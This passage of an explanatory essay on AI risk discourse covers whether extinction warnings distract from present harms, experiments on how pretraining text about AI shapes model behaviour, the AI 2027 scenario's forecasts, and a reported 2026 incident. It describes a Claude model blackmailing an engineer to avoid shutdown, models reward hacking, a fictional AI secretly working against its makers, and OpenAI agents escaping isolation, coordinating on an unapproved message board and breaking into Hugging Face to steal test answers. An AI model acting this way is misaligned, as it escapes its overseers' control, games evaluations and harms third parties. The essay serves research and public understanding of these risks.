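| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would appear to be confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

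The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and most of the ratings for immediate harm rose slightly too. The only result that looks like distraction is a 0.42-point fall in a rating for immediate harm in the second experiment, which only just missed significance. The larger third experiment found a small rise instead, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In that experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

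A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. A person can also rate two dangers at 8 out of 10 without choosing between them, while a finance minister with one budget has to choose.

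### Money, news and laws

There is much less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, concludes that the experiment is evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

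Swoboda and colleagues report that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money as concern about extinction grew, and that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms rose or held steady. This is evidence against an absolute decline in funding or interest, but it doesn't show whether those organisations would have received more if donors hadn't become interested in superintelligence. O'Sullivan argues that wealthy donors drew young researchers toward superintelligence. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many of them would otherwise have studied present harms.

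News coverage is similar. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarming stories about AI often take up existential themes. More of these stories could replace reports on biased software or on something unrelated to AI.

The laws support O'Sullivan's argument less than he suggests. Only one of the 13 chapters in the EU's AI Act is about general-purpose models, and some of that chapter's rules cover the models behind ordinary chatbots. Much of the rest covers present uses of AI, such as in hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of those rules, but its reasons were missing technical standards and the cost to business. President Trump had revoked Biden's order ten months earlier.

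Britain is a better example for the critics, because its government clearly put one set of harms above another. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse images as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so the change did not simply replace present harms with imaginary ones.

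A better test would compare how much time and money legislators and funders gave to present harms before and after the warnings of 2023. Researchers would need to account for ChatGPT, which increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

Neither side in this dispute emphasises the possibility that warnings about extinction have little lasting effect on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such messages have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. If so, the warnings may take less attention from other causes than critics fear, but they also achieve less than their authors hope.

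### Training models on text about AI

A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the internet. That text includes film plots about murderous computers and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. When someone tells the model to act as an AI assistant, it might behave the way AIs behave in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means aims or behaviour that people don't want.

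Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four language models on text that differed in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained one model on ordinary internet text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about evil non-human characters. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described AIs behaving well in the same kinds of situation.

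The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. In one, based on a passage from the AI 2027 scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of those its developers specified. Articles were the source of 2,671 questions, and the invented documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and tested whether the effect would spread beyond those situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

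| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. A model answering at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the extra stories of bad behaviour removed a slight preference for the good action without creating a clear preference for the bad one. This happened only on questions that resembled the stories. The filtered model's results are stronger evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed about 9% of the main training text, including neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the results don't show how much of the harm came from warnings.

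Companies train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the good examples. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to correct. But some of the damage lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training.

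Tice and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the experiment. They could afford to train each version only once. The test questions also only have a model choose between two written options, and a model that chooses well there may still choose badly when doing real work.

### Later tests on larger models

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on part of the same collection of documents, and then trained it to reason. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the documents about good and bad AIs had the expected effects, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic tests, where the model worked on tasks and could cheat or secretly break rules, neither set made a significant difference on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than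 the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI left out safety training and used only about 340 million tokens (pieces of words) of these documents, so a larger amount might have had more effect.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a similar pattern. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed cheating without demonstrating it. The rate of cheating in one small model rose from 4.1% to 7.2% when the documents described Claude as prone to cheat, and fell to 2.9% when they described Claude as honest. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects and greatly weakened the rest.

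Anthropic's later results favour the hypothesis more. In one of its tests, Claude could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and followed a pattern it had learned from science fiction. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

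The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Good stories could correct behaviour that had another source, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result without stories, by training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour in a group of similar tests fell almost to zero.

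*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later training can override what a model has read. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher that follows a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when 164 of the practice examples favoured profit over the charter. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

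If so few examples can undo the effect of so much training text, public discussion of AI risk is unlikely to determine how a carefully trained model behaves. For the same reason, companies can't rely on uplifting stories to make a model safe.

### Whether people should keep quiet

Some people have drawn the opposite lesson. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about Hu and colleagues' experiment, warns that publishing detailed descriptions of how AI might cause a disaster could make such a disaster more likely.

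This is a reason to be careful with some material, such as instructions for evading a particular safety test. But it is a weak reason to stop discussing the danger, because the experiments measure the effect of training data, which AI companies choose. The companies can leave a document out or add others that show an AI behaving well. Writers can also mark a page with a standard string of characters to ask developers to exclude it, though developers don't have to comply.

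Avoiding talk of AI catastrophe might not even produce the best training data. Many of Tice and colleagues' helpful documents describe an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power and decides against it. Someone had to think about those dangers before anyone could write the documents. The model trained on such examples behaved considerably better than the one whose training data contained very little about AI.

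### Whether warnings advertise the technology

Nature also complained that warnings attract investment and encourage countries to compete. O'Sullivan develops this complaint into a theory of how AI companies raise money. A company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation without steady profits. If the invention is also dangerous, the company can argue that it should build it before someone less responsible does.

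Swoboda and colleagues answer that no evidence shows talk of extinction caused the investment. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI funding, which rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success probably does explain most of the increase. Companies that dismiss the warnings have also spent heavily. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, called for attention to current problems instead of speculative ones while his company was investing billions in AI.

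But the critics could find better evidence in the history of the AI laboratories than they usually cite. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference organised by the group that later became MIRI. Elon Musk had already recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons when Altman wrote to him in 2015. Altman said it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two helped found OpenAI later that year. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety later founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

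Altman has since said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, did more than anyone to speed up AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

This weakens Swoboda and colleagues' explanation. If ChatGPT caused the boom, and fear of AI helped to create the company that made ChatGPT, then the warnings contributed to the boom indirectly, though nobody can say by how much. Neural networks had been improving rapidly since 2012, Google was already investing in them, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Without OpenAI, a similar product would probably still have appeared, somewhat later.

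The evidence that warnings drive competition between countries is weaker. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Vice President J. D. Vance told a Paris summit that year that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The administration dismisses the danger, so it evidently has other reasons to compete, including money and military power.

Warnings about AI and sales pitches for it both assume that it will become extraordinarily powerful. A reader can believe in the power and ignore the danger, or believe in both and decide to build the AI first, as Szilárd did with the atomic bomb. A warning is more likely to lead readers to race if it presents superintelligence as inevitable, because the only question left is who gets it. Arguing for a ban avoids this problem by asking everyone to stop, but it works only if people believe their competitors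 will stop too.

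## The AI 2027 scenario: whether imagined futures help people prepare

People who warn about superintelligence often tell stories about it, and they usually argue that imagining a danger in detail helps others prepare. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit. It describes month by month how a company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. There is now some evidence on whether the story helped people prepare, because it contains dozens of dated predictions and in July 2026 AI agents did something that resembled one of its warnings.

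### How the project built the story

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he predicted models that reason in writing, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and he worked there on scenario planning until he left in 2024.

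He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that the group spent nearly a year on hundreds of predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn them into a narrative. The story is supported by five forecasts, which cover the supply of computing power, when AI could replace programmers, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might develop, and how well companies could protect their models from theft. The group wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again.

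*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises. In each one, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing parts such as the American president, the head of an AI company, the Chinese government and the AI itself. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, most games end with superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, and a few escalate into a world war.

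The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI does more and more of its research. In late 2027 the staff find signs that the newest model is secretly working against them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending they carry on for fear of losing to China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they bring in outside researchers and replace the model with others whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. The group wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

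The project said its story aimed for "predictive accuracy" and was not a recommendation. It hoped that describing a whole future would reveal questions people miss when they consider one issue at a time, and compared this to the American military's rehearsals of a war over Taiwan. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

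### How its predictions have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the speed in the story. At that rate, events that take a year in the story would take about 18 months. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that coding agents would work more like employees but often bungle their tasks. The table gives some results from that grading and from another that Lifland and colleagues published in August.

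| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
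| China begins to merge its AI research under the state | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction separately gives 75% instead of 65%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, and the group didn't want that subject to dominate. In August, after dropping some old predictions, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. Its largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least by the survey it had chosen.

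In August, the measure furthest behind the scenario was how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's November study of Anthropic is right, the speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario. This change came mainly from new evidence, since AI is unlikely to have gone from well behind schedule to well ahead of it in three months.

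The story's estimate of the computing power needed for this progress was also probably too high. OpenBrain trains a model with 4 × 10^27 operations around the end of 2025, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a fortieth of that.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong, listed 53 of the scenario's predictions in April 2026 and rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The 27 make up 51% of all the predictions but 87% of those with a clear rating, so a critic could quote the first figure and a supporter the second.

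This is a good record for such a detailed story, but it covers the part that was easier to predict. The group says its forecast through the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends in straight lines, and becomes much more uncertain after that. Superintelligence and both endings come in that later period. Many of the successful predictions so far would also fit a future in which AI keeps improving but never becomes superintelligent.

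### The argument over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examined the calculations behind the date. Part of the model projects the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

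Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as in the simple model of an intelligence explosion with r above 1. Here that time is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite in under four years even if today's AI could only manage tasks that take a person a nanosecond.

titotal found little justification for this curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40%. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal drew two curves that fitted them almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. A graph that members of the project had shared as its prediction also turned out not to come from the model. Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

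The group accepted some of the criticisms in its reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, and paid titotal and another critic $500 each. In the simpler version of the model, the corrections and a few other improvements moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

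The group kept the accelerating curve because an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite horizon. It also argued that a flawed model is better than intuition alone, since people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI won't take over legal work too soon, even if they never make an explicit forecast.

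titotal was right that the model couldn't support a precise date. A correction of more than two years is very large for a forecast that looked only about two years ahead. But the story needed only a reasonable chance that such a programmer would arrive in 2027, and 30% is enough to justify some preparation. Nor did the revised dates settle the matter. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), from a forecasting company that had given the project more cautious estimates, shows Kokotajlo and Lifland moving toward its later dates during 2025 and then back again in early 2026. They now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

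### Where scenarios have helped

A scenario can be useful even if it doesn't come true, because it may show people options they hadn't considered and early signs to watch for. The best-known example comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, most of the industry expected plentiful oil at stable prices. Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack, noticed that some oil-producing countries would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, and so would have little reason to pump more. The planners described futures in which those governments held back supplies and prices rose sharply.

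In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that Shell's managers understood the change sooner than their competitors did and cut back their plans for new refineries. The scenario had given them a reason to treat the price rise as lasting, when they might otherwise have waited for prices to fall, although it hadn't predicted when the crisis would come.

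Most of the evidence for this account comes from Shell's own planners, who had an interest in the method's success. Wack admitted that the early presentations had little effect on many managers. People also remember Shell, like Szilárd, for having been right.

Governments provide a more mixed example. In July 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Rescuers and medical teams used parts of the plans from the exercise, but officials had not finished planning transport for people stranded in the city, even though they had foreseen the problem.

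### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely, but it often makes the story more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was higher, even though an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension.

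A chain of likely steps has the same effect. Suppose a story about AI has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The steps below resemble those in many stories about superintelligence, and the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Chance that the story is still true |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most programming at a leading company | 80% |
| This greatly speeds up AI research | 64% |
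| The research produces a superintelligence | 51% |
| The superintelligence has aims its makers didn't intend | 41% |
| People lose control of it | 33% |

A reader who finds every step convincing may finish the story about 80% sure of the ending, when the chance of this particular story is 33%. But people could also lose control in other ways, for example if a company built a superintelligence without automating its research first. The outcome is therefore more likely than any one route to it, so showing that a scenario is unlikely doesn't show that its ending is unlikely.

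In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described testing the effect of scenarios on experts. He had them estimate the chances of several possible futures, including whether Quebec would leave Canada, and then imagine in detail how each might come about. They raised their estimates for so many of the futures that the totals came to well over 100%, although only one could happen. The open-minded experts, who usually made the best forecasts, were the most affected. They could easily think of ways for almost anything to happen.

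This is a serious problem for *AI 2027* as a forecast. People who have spent four hours playing through the arrival of superintelligence will probably think it more likely afterwards, whatever the facts. The results of the games can't correct this, because every game begins after somebody has built a superhuman programmer. Most games end in superintelligence, but we can't use that to estimate how likely the starting point is.

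The problem is smaller if people use the story only to look for weaknesses and warning signs, and estimate its probability separately. The project published separate estimates. But titotal suspected that readers took *AI 2027* so seriously because it combined a compelling story with apparently rigorous research, and probably few of them read the appendices.

Planners at Shell also used several scenarios that differed from the start, so that managers wouldn't prepare for only one future. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same history until late 2027, and progress doesn't stall in either. A government preparing for AI would also need scenarios in which progress stalls, or in which AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

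### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another, but they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI at first reported that they wanted solutions to the test. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and secondarily to steal the answers.

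*AI 2027* anticipated some of this. In the story, training an AI to write code and use the web also makes it a good hacker, and OpenBrain's models sometimes hide their failures to get better ratings. By January 2027 the company's safety team finds that its newest model could break into other computers, copy itself there and avoid detection, though nobody knows whether it would try to. When the group graded its predictions in February 2026, it still wasn't sure how well AI could hack without human help, but it had an answer five months later.

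By July 2026, however, real incidents had given a more direct warning, and nobody needed a story to know that agents might escape from isolated environments to cheat on tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also done so, and that METR had recently documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

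### What OpenAI had planned and what came afterwards

OpenAI had one important measure ready by December 2023, when it published its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes the precautions to take when a model reaches them. The highest threshold, Critical, describes abilities that no model had at the time. OpenAI promised safeguards for any model that reaches it, during development as well as before release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies.

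OpenAI used the framework after the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the break-in as one reason for new safeguards, along with preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, though only some training stopped (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

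Other measures came later:

| Measure | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in some training | August 2026 | The attack, and a threshold set in advance |
| Pause in training and testing the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Guidelines for safety cases | 28 September 2026 | Long use in other dangerous industries |
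| Outside assessors working inside OpenAI | November 2026 | Earlier outside testing, and METR's call for independent investigations |

Sam Altman had been considering a longer slowdown before the September pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with competing companies. He did so after resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI eventually paused alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company has since run its frontier training without live internet access and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

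Keeping an AI off the internet is an old idea. For decades, writers have imagined an AI escaping from an isolated computer, but a leading AI company made complete isolation its rule only after its models had escaped twice. As with Hurricane Pam, foreseeing the problem wasn't enough to get people to implement the solution.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats aviation and nuclear power as the models to follow. Those industries learned largely from accidents, as did offshore oil. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers had already proposed safety cases for AI by 2024, in a paper that Larsen helped to write. OpenAI could therefore adopt an existing method, which came from experience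 in other industries at least as much as from imagined futures of AI.

### What scenarios can take credit for

The clearest effect of hypothetical thinking is the Critical threshold. To write it, OpenAI's staff had to imagine a danger that didn't exist, and the company cited the threshold by name when the danger seemed close. Like Shell's managers, they had decided beforehand what sort of evidence should worry them. But the threshold and the attack came up together in August, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause.

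There is no public evidence that *AI 2027* influenced any of these decisions. It could have, because OpenAI researchers have played the game and members of the project gave a talk at the company. OpenAI's decision to pause and let in outsiders also looks rather like the slowdown ending, but the company had obvious reasons to do both because its agents had just attacked another firm, and METR had publicly asked for independent investigations.

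The story reached politicians. Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. But that doesn't mean it changed what they do. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the United States might have to pause, he said he didn't know and worried that China wouldn't pause too, which is the reasoning that leads to disaster in the story's race ending.

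The project, which has run its game more than 30 times, could test its method more directly by randomly assigning half of its future volunteers to play the game and half to read a plain list of the same risks. A few months later, both groups could plan a response to an unfamiliar AI emergency, and judges who didn't know which group was which could score the plans. The project could also ask both groups how likely they think superintelligence is, before and after they play or read, to see whether the game has the effect that Tetlock found.
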